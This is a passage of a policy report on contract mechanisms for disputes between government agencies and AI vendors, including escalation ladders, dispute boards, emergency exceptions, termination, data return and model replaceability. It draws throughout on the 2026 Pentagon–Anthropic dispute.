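By April 25, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, the company had filed two lawsuits, and both courts had issued their first orders. A company could appeal the day after the officer's decision, but the board would still need time to hear the case. The U.S. Code provides an accelerated procedure for disputes of $100,000 or less, which boards should finish within 180 days where possible. Even on that schedule, a ruling might not have come until late October, eight months after Hegseth set his deadline.

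Sixty days is reasonable for a claim about extra costs, since the officer has to check invoices and consult lawyers. It is a maximum, and an officer could answer a simple question about a license in a day. But the Act has no emergency procedure that would require this, and a pending claim would not have stopped Hegseth from using his powers under other statutes.

### Escalation and expert determination in the UK

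British standard terms require more steps before the parties go to court. Under the Core Terms, which the Crown Commercial Service wrote for many of the UK government's central purchasing agreements, senior representatives with authority to settle the dispute must meet within 28 days of a written request. If the meeting fails, the parties can try mediation. After that, the courts of England and Wales decide, unless the public buyer chooses arbitration, which the supplier cannot do.

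The UK's Model Services Contract, meant for large and complex services, adds expert determination. If talks fail on a technical matter, either side can ask to refer it to an independent expert, who should decide within 30 working days of appointment if possible. The decision binds both sides unless the expert materially departed from the agreed procedure. This process would suit a dispute over whether a new model passed its acceptance test, but would be a poor way to decide whether a search of location records counts as surveillance, which is mainly a question of law and policy.

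The main advantage of the British terms over the American system is that the parties agree to the senior meeting when they sign the contract, before any dispute arises. Under the US rules, either side can refuse mediation once a dispute has begun. A 28-day period would have been far too long for the Pentagon's deadline, but a vendor with such a clause could at least insist on the meeting. The British terms are no easier on a vendor with a safety objection, because they also require the supplier to keep performing during a dispute.

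## Escalation steps, neutral experts and outside oversight

The UK's standard terms provide in advance for a senior meeting and a technical expert to handle disputes. American highway departments have used similar arrangements since the 1970s, and some have counted the results. An AI contract could use these arrangements, although most would need much shorter deadlines.

### Officials, committees, experts and boards

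An escalation ladder is a list of named officials on each side, with a deadline at each level. If the people at one level can't agree in time, their superiors take over. The Colorado Department of Transportation uses a ladder in its road contracts, set out in its *Revision of Section 105 Dispute Resolution* (2025). The project engineer must meet the contractor within 15 days of receiving a detailed request and decide within another seven. A contractor who rejects the decision has seven days to take the dispute to the resident engineer, the next official up. The two sides then meet weekly for up to 30 days, and the contractor must send someone with authority above the project level.

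Under Colorado's rules, neither side can win a dispute by failing to respond. If the department misses a deadline, the contractor can move to the next level. A contractor who doesn't answer a denial within seven days is treated as having accepted it.

A standing joint committee meets whether or not there is a dispute. Each side appoints the same number of members, who discuss planned model versions, new uses and requests the model wrongly refused. A vendor that plans to retire a model in March could learn in January that the agency's tests will run until May. The Anthropic executive who questioned a military operation could have put the question to such a committee in writing. But the committee can act only when both sides agree, and the contracting officer must sign any change to the contract.

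The UK's Model Services Contract uses expert determination for technical matters. In this process, a specialist can run tests and inspect records without a trial-like hearing. The parties agree beforehand whether the specialist's decision binds them. A binding decision is hard to overturn, so the contract should define the question narrowly.

A dispute board is a panel, usually of three people, that the parties ideally appoint at the start of a project. In Colorado, each side picks one member of a three-person board, and those two pick the third. A standing board there meets every 120 to 180 days, so its members already know the project when a dispute arises. If both sides ask, the board gives a one-page advisory opinion within five days of hearing them. For a formal dispute, it holds a hearing within 30 days and makes a recommendation within another 30. Either side can reject the recommendation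 but must explain why within 14 days. A court can later read the recommendation. Many international construction contracts make the board's decision binding unless an arbitrator changes it.

In Colorado, a standing board's recommendation would come about four and a half months after the contractor's detailed request if everyone involved used the full time allowed. The times in this table are suggestions for an AI contract.

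| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | How fast | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation ladder | Any written disagreement | Named officials from both sides | 10 working days for three levels | Only if both sides sign |
| Joint committee | Planned changes, new uses, early complaints | Equal numbers from each side | Monthly, or within two days if urgent | Only if both sides sign |
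| Expert determination | One technical question | An independent specialist | 10 to 30 working days | If the parties agreed that it would |
| Dispute board | Disputes over facts or contract wording | Neutrals who know the contract | Opinion in 5 days, full ruling in 60 | Advisory, or binding until someone overturns it |

### What dispute boards have achieved in construction

The first formal dispute board worked on the second bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel, which the state put out to bid in 1975. Claims over the first bore had cost the state about $50 million. The second produced four minor claims, the largest for $550,000. Glover (2025) describes the case in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, a review of 50 years of research. He is a construction lawyer who heads the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), which promotes the boards, and he discusses the bias this could bring.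 The tunnel is a weak test of the boards because both sides badly wanted to avoid a repeat and the builders presumably knew the rock better the second time.

A DRBF survey presented in 2018 provides the most useful count of actual decisions. It covered 231 projects, nearly all under the same family of international standard contracts. Of 512 decisions or recommendations, the parties complied with 66% immediately and took 32, or 6%, to arbitration. Arbitrators overturned seven. Glover reports this as 1.4% of all the decisions, but it is also 22% of those that reached arbitration.

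Promotional figures are based on the most flattering of these measures. DRBF's *Dispute Board FAQs* puts the share of decisions that never went to arbitration or court at 85% to 98%. The 2018 survey's result falls within that range, but in 28% of its cases the parties neither complied immediately nor went to arbitration. Some may have complied late or settled on other terms, and some may have given up.

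California's transport department offers better evidence because in 2000 it made boards compulsory on contracts above $10 million, so contractors on those projects didn't choose to have them. Arbitration filings fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 a year between 2013 and 2017. Other things also changed over those years, perhaps including the number of contracts.

The California boards considered 1,182 issues and favored the contractor on 48%, the department on 37% and neither side clearly on the rest. The department accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. Each side accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations that clearly favored neither. At these rates, both sides accepted at most about 54% of all recommendations. Since few disputes reached arbitration, many of the rejected recommendations probably still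 helped the parties settle.

Selection is a more serious problem in Florida's figures. A 2002 audit found that projects with boards ran 1.84% over schedule on average, against 19.1% for 60 projects without them. Cost overruns were 12.12% with boards and 17.89% without. But the dollar amounts behind those percentages imply that the average contract was worth about $13.8 million with a board and $8.1 million without one. Larger projects may also have had more experienced managers, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the boards.

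The newest survey, *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), is larger but relies on people's recollections. Its 213 respondents, who included individuals and organizations, reported 4,019 boards. Most answered anonymously, so some boards may be counted more than once. The process usually took 76 to 90 days, and most respondents said that disputes went on to court or arbitration no more than 10% of the time. Individual practitioners said parties followed non-binding recommendations "most of the time", while companies said they did so only "sometimes". Both groups reported good compliance with binding decisions. Only 34 companies took part, but their answers suggest that a party with a lot at stake shouldn't count on the other side to follow a non-binding recommendation.

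Boards probably reduce litigation, but the studies can't show by how much. Nobody has assigned boards to projects at random, and parties that agree to a board may already be less inclined to sue. Several of the surveys also went to people who attend the DRBF's conferences. In the DRBF survey, the direct cost of a board was 0.05% to 0.5% of the contract price. On a $200 million AI contract, the two sides would split a cost of $100,000 to $1 million.

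Construction disputes are also easier to settle than many AI disputes, because most concern time and money and both sides want the project finished. The surveys include a few information technology projects but report no results for disputes over limits on how a customer may use a product. US federal agencies also have little recent experience with dispute boards. According to *DR Boards*, a chapter on a US government website about dispute resolution, federal use of them has apparently declined, perhaps because the boards of contract appeals offer other ways to settle.

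### Which questions suit a neutral

A neutral expert is most useful when a test or a record can answer the question. An expert could have tested part of Anthropic's claim about Claude's reliability in autonomous warfare by measuring how often the model mistook civilian trucks for military ones in daylight, in fog and when the trucks were disguised.

The expert still couldn't decide how many mistakes are acceptable. If commanders and the vendor agree on a limit of one error in 1,000, the model would need to handle about 3,000 representative cases without an error. That is ten times as many as in the botulism test, where the limit was 1%. The cases would then change in a war, because an enemy who learns what fools the model will use it again. The result should therefore expire after a set time or when conditions change.

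No such test exists for the ban on mass surveillance. An expert could measure how often a model links a message to the wrong person, but a perfectly accurate model might make the surveillance more objectionable. Voters and legislators should decide whether a government should watch its citizens this way, and a panel of engineers has no special authority on that question.

Disputes over contract wording fall between the two. If a contract bans "tracking individuals", a board with a lawyer on it can give a useful opinion on whether a search for stolen vehicles counts, because it would be applying a policy both sides had already accepted. It couldn't decide what a new contract should say, so it could not have settled the Pentagon's demand for an any-lawful-use clause. But the board might have dealt with the reliability claim and the questioned operation before they became reasons for distrust.

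### An urgent exception, hour by hour

Contracts that limit how an agency can use a model need a procedure for emergencies, as shown by the Pentagon's alarm at the idea of phoning Anthropic for an exception. In a hypothetical example, a security agency uses a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The contract bans using it to track identifiable people in the United States unless life is in immediate danger.

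Thieves take a radioactive source from a hospital depot at 10 p.m. on a Friday. The agency lawfully obtains location records for 400 phones that were nearby and wants the model to find which ones left along the thieves' route. A duty official, whom the contract names by position, sends the vendor one page describing the danger, the data, the legal basis and the narrowest search that would help.

| Time | What happens | Interim rule |
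|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10 p.m. | The duty official certifies a danger to life | The agency may search the 400 phones for 72 hours |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | The vendor's deadline to agree or object | The search continues either way |
| Saturday | The agency asks to add 9,000 phones belonging to the suspects' contacts | The wider search waits |
| Monday, noon | Three cleared experts rule | The first search may continue for a week, but the wider one may not start |
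| Within 30 days | The experts and an inspector review the whole episode | The ban applies again |

During the first 72 hours, the vendor can object but can't block the search, and the agency's duty official can switch off the relevant filter. In return, a person must check every match before anyone acts on it, the system must log each request, and the agency may not use the results for anything else. By Saturday the model has narrowed the 400 phones to six.

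The agency can certify an emergency only once per event. Otherwise it could issue a new certificate every three days and never face the ban. The wider search therefore needs the panel's approval, which the chair can give within six hours if lives depend on it. The agency can't explain how 9,000 more phones would help it find the source, so the panel refuses.

The contract also has to cover a late ruling. The exception ends after 72 hours if the agency withholds the log from the panel, but continues if the vendor causes the delay. The later review checks whether the danger was real and whether the agency deleted the records of the other 394 phones. If the official had no reasonable basis for the certificate, the agency pays an agreed sum and needs advance approval for any exception in the next six months.

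This default favors the agency because a wrong refusal could kill people, while a wrong approval exposes 400 people to a short, recorded search. The parties might reverse the default for a use with irreversible mistakes, such as letting a model choose whom to attack without human approval. The agency would then have to rely on people instead of the model until the panel ruled.

Even a one-page form takes too long to complete during a missile attack. The contract should permanently permit uses this urgent, as Anthropic said it had offered to do for missile defense, and have the panel review them afterward. The interim rule is useful even for a fixed copy that the vendor can't block, because the officer then knows that acting first won't breach the contract.

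A harder objection is that private experts would make decisions that belong to the government. Wei and Shu argue that escalation rules and final approval of an action should stay with the state, whichever company supplies the model. American courts are also wary of handing public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

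The panel in the example decides only whether the license covers a search. The agency's leaders can still order the same search with other tools or end the contract. Because federal law restricts binding arbitration by agencies, a US contract might have to make the panel's ruling advisory. The contract could still require an official who rejects the ruling to give written reasons to the agency's inspector general.

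### Secrecy and independence

Classified disputes need a panel of neutrals who already have security clearances. Vetting takes too long to start once an urgent dispute arises, so the parties would have to choose the panel's members when they sign the contract and appoint substitutes for those who are ill or away. The panel could then examine an operation and tell the vendor's executives only whether it fell within the exception. Some programs are so closely held that even this would be difficult. The government also controls the clearances, so it could remove an inconvenient member by revoking that person's clearance.

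Either side might try to influence the board subtly. Colorado's contracts bar private conversations with board members and require candidates to disclose past jobs, financial ties and professional relationships with either party. A party can object to a candidate over these disclosures, but neither party can dismiss a member without the other's agreement. The parties split the board's costs equally.

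These rules would be harder to apply in AI. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies, and many who hold security clearances have worked for the Pentagon. An agency with dozens of contracts could also offer a friendly expert far more future work than a single vendor could. A contract could reduce the temptation to favor the agency by limiting repeat appointments and having an outside body choose the chair.

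Distrust of neutrals is common even in construction. In the King's College London survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 83% of individual practitioners said they had only very rarely suspected a chair of bias, compared with 48% of companies. Suspicion usually arose from a member's relationship with the other side. Many public agencies believe that arbitrators generally favor contractors, according to the National Academies' *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024).

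Win rates alone can't show whether a board is biased. California's boards sided with contractors more often than with the department, but contractors may have dropped their weak cases before a hearing. Publishing the outcome of each case helps more, because outsiders can then compare similar cases. In Colorado, CDOT's public list, *Dispute Review Board Recommendations*, shows which recommendations the parties accepted or rejected. A security agency could at least publish how many exceptions it claimed and how many the panel upheld.

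### Testing bodies and inspectors general

Government testers could supply some of the expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, both evaluate advanced models. They have technical staff and can handle some secrets that a university laboratory can't. But the American center answers to the same president as the Pentagon, so a vendor in Anthropic's position might not see it as neutral. Such a body would be more acceptable if it ran an agreed test and reported the results than if it judged the whole dispute.

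The Pentagon has its own testing office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that a Senate bill would require this office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The article also reported that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. An office with more to test and far fewer staff would struggle to answer an urgent question within days.

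A common test could save some of that time. According to LawAI, a research institute, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The act also created a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. The committee could give a vendor a senior person to talk to but not a neutral decision, because it belongs to the Pentagon alone.

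Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside agencies. They can demand records that a vendor would never see and report what they find to Congress, so they are well placed to establish whether an agency kept to a use limit. But they can't order the agency to stop a violation, and their investigations often take months. The defense secretary can also block some investigations that touch on intelligence or military plans, though Congress must then be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, so a vendor may doubt how freely their successors can criticize the administration.

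A contract could still make good use of an inspector by requiring the agency to send its exception logs to the inspector automatically, so that an investigation wouldn't depend on a leak. It could also let the vendor's cleared engineers report a suspected breach to the inspector without telling their own managers about secret work.

### What Congress did in 2026

Congress can decide policy questions that experts can't. It can also call officials to testify in closed hearings and refuse to fund a program. Lawfare reported that the fiscal 2026 act had already given Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them.

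The break with Anthropic led to proposals for firmer rules. By March 11, Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill to limit AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly later added language on human authority over lethal force to the annual defense bill.

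The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of that bill in June, with bipartisan support for the AI provisions. The bill would require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would also bar using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang found this protection less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

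Two of the committee's less prominent provisions would help settle disputes. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. An expert could then start from this evidence instead of the two sides' conflicting recollections.

The committee did not give Anthropic everything it wanted. In its text, the committee accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them, as long as people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the president on June 5 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. The House committee's version was shorter and left more details to the Pentagon.

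Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar agencies from blacklisting companies that decline to deploy high-risk technology. A House committee rejected it 16–25, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the fiscal 2027 bill, based on the Senate committee's version and the one the House had passed in July. The House released its text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that the chambers had not resolved everything. Negotiators could change or drop the June language on AI. The bill was not yet law, so nine months after Schiff began drafting, vendors and agencies still couldn't rely on a new statute to settle what the Pentagon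 may do with AI.

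## Ending the relationship in an orderly way

When an agency and a vendor can't settle a dispute, either may decide to leave, and how hard it would be to leave affects how both behave long before then. If the agency could replace a model within a month, the vendor has to take its complaints seriously. If replacing it would take two years, the agency may accept conditions it dislikes, which economists call the hold-up problem. The side that can leave more easily can bargain harder, even if it never mentions leaving. The best time to agree on exit terms is therefore at signing, when neither side knows which of them will want to leave.

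### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose a benefits agency pays $10 million a year for a model and needs it for three more years, so the remaining business is worth $30 million. The vendor proposes a new safety condition that would cost the agency $2 million a year in staff time. The agency says it will move to a rival instead. The vendor should believe this only if leaving would cost the agency less than accepting the condition:

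S + T × p < T × c

Here S is the one-time cost of switching, T is the number of years left, p is the extra amount the rival charges each year, and c is the yearly cost of the condition. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | S | T | p | Cost of leaving | Cost of accepting | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | No |
| Second vendor ready | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
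| Second vendor ready but more expensive | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | No |
| Second vendor ready, one year left | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | No |

Without preparation, switching would cost 30% of the remaining contract value, so the vendor can dismiss a threat to leave. With a second vendor ready, switching would cost 10%, and the agency would save $3 million by leaving. If keeping the second vendor ready costs $800,000 a year, or $2.4 million over three years, this dispute alone would justify the expense only if the agency thought the chance of such a demand was above 80%. An agency that would suffer badly from a sudden loss of service has a stronger reason to prepare.

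The contract's value matters more to the vendor. If the vendor earns a 20% profit, it would lose $6 million when the agency left, so it would probably drop a condition that it valued at less than that. If the agency could also bar it from subcontracts that earn $15 million, refusing the agency's terms would cost it $21 million. The power to exclude a vendor therefore helps an agency in negotiations even when the agency never uses it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite such a threat, so these sums don't predict what a vendor will do when it thinks a principle is at stake.

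### Termination and non-renewal

Termination for convenience is the easiest way for the government to end a contract. Under the FAR's standard terms for commercial products, the agency pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges that the vendor can show resulted from the termination. If an agency ends a $12 million one-year subscription after four months, it owes about $4 million plus charges such as the cost of computers the vendor had reserved for the agency. It owes no profit on the other eight months. A vendor can challenge the termination on the grounds that the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, but these challenges seldom succeed.

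The vendor has no matching right to end the contract. GSA's standard commercial terms bar a supplier from suspending or ending the government's license on its own, even if it believes the agency has broken the license. The supplier has to file a claim and keep performing. Many contracts also give the agency options to extend at set prices, which the vendor can't refuse. A vendor that sells one year with four option years has therefore agreed to a five-year contract that only the agency can leave. If the vendor wants a way out, such as a right to withdraw on six months' notice, it has to negotiate one.

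Termination for cause requires a failure to perform. Unless the failure is a late delivery, the contracting officer normally sends a cure notice first, which traditionally gives the vendor at least ten days to fix the problem. Ten days is too short for faults that come from a model's training, so an AI contract should allow longer for them. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement. If a judge later finds that the agency lacked good cause, the termination is treated as a termination for convenience. A vendor that declines a new clause has not failed to perform, so the agency can't terminate for cause to punish the refusal.

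Under GSA's June 2026 draft clause, the contractor would have owed "reasonable decommissioning costs" for removing a model if the contracting officer ended the contract for cause over a violation of GSA's "unbiased AI principles" that the contractor had not fixed after specific written notice. According to Crowell & Moring, the March draft had no cure period, no cap on the cost and no duty for the government to disclose its reasons. The June draft required disclosure and capped the cost at a percentage of contract value. Letson and colleagues explain that the contracting officer would set the percentage at award. On a $5 million contract, a 10% cap would limit the contractor's bill to $500,000. If removal cost $800,000, the agency would pay the other $300,000.

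The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that bidders couldn't judge the risk while the percentage was blank. It also pointed out that the draft allowed contractors to fix a violation but set no deadline, and suggested 30 or 60 days. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted GSA to remove the liability altogether because it would discourage companies from selling AI to the government.

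The objection is strongest for a contractor that built its product on another company's model and can't retrain it. But if contractors never pay, the agency pays the whole cost of a failure it didn't cause. GSA could have published the cap before bidding and limited the liability to faults the contractor could have prevented. The final clause dropped most of the principles, so the grounds for charging a contractor are presumably narrower now. Agencies could still adapt the June terms to other failures, such as a model that misses its agreed test score.

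Non-renewal is the gentlest way to end the relationship, because both sides know the end date and neither has to accuse the other of anything. But a party with an urgent objection may have to wait a year or more for the contract to end.

### Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to find objects such as vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew its contract when it ended in March 2019. The company kept working until then, so the Pentagon had about nine months to prepare. Other firms, notably Palantir, continued the project.

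Google lost little by leaving. Executives reportedly told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. Some current and former defense officials criticized the decision, but the Pentagon did not bar Google from other work, and in 2022 the company won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract. By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

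The break with Anthropic was much more abrupt, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Hegseth posted on February 27 that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for "no more than six months" to allow a "seamless transition". The Pentagon was ordering Anthropic to provide much the same help that Amodei had offered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department in early March to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September.

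Contractors had a harder time. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, describes the experience of four trade associations' members. Contractors had to find every use of Claude in their Pentagon work, replace it, and certify in writing that they had done so. The memorandum allowed 180 days for this too, but members reported that the Pentagon wanted them to start complying within days or weeks. The chief information officer barred ordinary waivers and would grant temporary exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", to parts of the Pentagon that could show they had no viable alternative.

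TechNet and the other associations wrote that replacing Claude would in some cases take at least six months of development, including lost productivity, to reach the same level of security. A contractor in that position would have used up the whole 180 days before certifying anything. Some firms had found no good substitute for certain tasks. Software that Claude had helped write was a particular problem, because contractors often couldn't tell which lines came from the model. The brief contains no dollar figures, and the associations were supporting Anthropic's case, so it is better evidence of what the work involved than of its total cost.

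The Pentagon seems to have missed its own 180-day deadline. On September 11, about ten days after the deadline passed, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials still had classified work to move. The litigation may explain some of the delay, since the District Court had blocked several of the orders in March. The officials' October target covered only classified work. It is much harder to establish how much of Claude's output remains in contractors' products.

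Google's exit went more smoothly partly because Maven was a single project at an early stage, while the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude in its classified systems. The Pentagon also had reason not to wait for its agreement with Anthropic to lapse, since the agreement ran until July 2027 and the two bans would have stayed in force until then.

### Transition help and data return

The agency and vendor can agree in the original contract, before either wants to leave, that the vendor will help with a handover. The FAR's longstanding continuity clause for vital services requires a contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days after the contract ends, at the government's expense. For AI, it may be more useful to end the handover when the replacement passes the agency's acceptance test than after a fixed number of days. The vendor could keep the old model running at the current price until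 then, with a nine-month limit so that the agency can't delay forever. The existing limits on use should stay in force throughout the handover. Otherwise the agency could use the model in ways the vendor had objected to, or the vendor could add restrictions while the agency had no alternative.

The agency also needs its data. GSA's June draft required contractors to let agencies export prompts, uploaded files, past interactions and knowledge bases in standard formats, to provide tools for moving them, and not to add charges that would materially hinder the transfer. The Business Software Alliance warned that customers of hosted software may not be able to export everything in a form that another service can use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contractors to be allowed to use their ordinary export tools and charge for unusual work. An agency can test whether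 those tools are good enough by exporting a sample in the first year and loading it into another vendor's service.

An agency may own custom work that it can't use with another model. The June draft gave the government ownership of custom developments but left the underlying model with its developer. If a vendor has adjusted its model using 5,000 corrected benefit decisions, the adjustment will normally work only with that model. The agency should therefore make sure it gets the decisions back so it can use them to adjust another model.

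The draft also required the contractor to permanently delete all government data, including every backup, when the contract ended, unless the contracting officer directed otherwise in writing. The coalition objected that automatic backups take time to expire and that a company may have to preserve records for a lawsuit. In a dispute, early deletion could destroy the best evidence of the agency's requests and the model's refusals. The parties could instead have a neutral custodian hold a sealed copy of the logs until the deadlines for claims and appeals have passed.

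### Making a model easier to replace

A second vendor helps only if its model is ready for real work. An agency could send that model 5% of routine tasks, so that its security approvals stay current and staff know how to use it. Buying two products isn't enough if both run on the same company's model. In a dispute over permitted use, a second vendor also doesn't help if it sets the same limits as the first.

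A common interface lets the agency's software send the same request to either model and receive answers in the same format, so the agency doesn't have to rewrite every program that uses one. The models may still behave differently, and instructions that staff have refined for one may work badly with another.

The agency needs tests it can reuse with different models. A food safety agency might keep 2,000 old laboratory reports, along with the facts that a good summary of each must contain, such as the germ, the product and the batch number. It can have any model summarize the reports and then count the missing facts. A test that scores answers by how closely they match the old model's wording would favor the old model even when a new one was more accurate.

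Escrow could protect an agency if a vendor closes or withdraws a model early. A neutral firm holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and releases them to the agency after an event specified in the contract. The agency would also need the software that runs the model, suitable computers and a license to keep using the model. It should test the deposited copy on its own machines, because otherwise it may not discover a missing file until the vendor has gone.

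Vendors have good reasons to resist escrow. A model's weights are among their most valuable secrets, and another copy gives thieves another target. Letson and colleagues note that under GSA's June draft, contractors didn't have to disclose weights, so an agency would have to negotiate escrow separately. A vendor would also want its usage limits to apply to the released copy, or an agency could escape them by provoking the vendor to withdraw. Even a successful release gives the agency only an aging model that perhaps nobody can improve. An agency that already holds a fixed copy gains little from escrow and mainly needs the right to keep using that copy.

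Wei and Shu propose designing military systems so that any model can be replaced. In their design, commercial models only analyze information. State-controlled software chooses which model gets a task, puts the answers into a common format, applies the state's own limits, keeps records, and requires human approval before anyone acts. If a model becomes unavailable, the system switches to another or continues with reduced functions. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service, or failed certification.

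That question would have been useful to the Pentagon before 2026, but the design is unproved. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and keep their system's internal methods secret. They don't report a trial that replaced one model with another and measured the errors, delay or cost. A replacement could answer in the right format and still miss a missile launcher that the old model would have found. State-owned software also can't remove a refusal that comes from a model's training. It can only send the request to another model, which may also refuse. If a contractor builds the control software, that contractor may be harder to replace than any model.

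### The case against easy exit

A vendor may be unwilling to customize a product for an agency that can leave on short notice. Suppose it spends $6 million adapting a model for classified networks and expects to recover the money evenly over three years. If the agency leaves after one year, the vendor is $4 million short. The contract could require the agency to pay an exit fee that starts at $6 million and falls by $2 million a year. Multi-year federal contracts can already include a cancellation charge that declines this way.

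The exit payment has to match what the vendor actually invested, because any payment also weakens the agency's bargaining position. In the earlier example, the agency with a second vendor ready could leave for $3 million or accept a condition that would cost it $6 million. An exit payment of $2 million would raise the cost of leaving to $5 million, so the agency could still credibly threaten to leave. With a payment of $4 million, leaving would cost $7 million, which is more than accepting the condition, and the vendor could ignore the threat.

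An agency that can leave easily may also be less willing to compromise. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that customers who can easily go elsewhere have less reason to complain and press for improvements. An agency with four interchangeable vendors might drop one that warns about a model's reliability without checking whether the warning is right. Hegseth reminded Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

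A better remedy is to make the agency find out what leaving would cost before it gives notice. Making exit harder would be less reliable, because a vendor whose customer can't leave has little reason to compromise. The Pentagon's decision imposed much of the work on contractors, whose costs officials could easily overlook. A contract could require a written estimate that includes those costs, then 30 days between the notice and the first shutdown, during which senior officials from both sides must meet. The agency could still suspend a model immediately if it found a security flaw.
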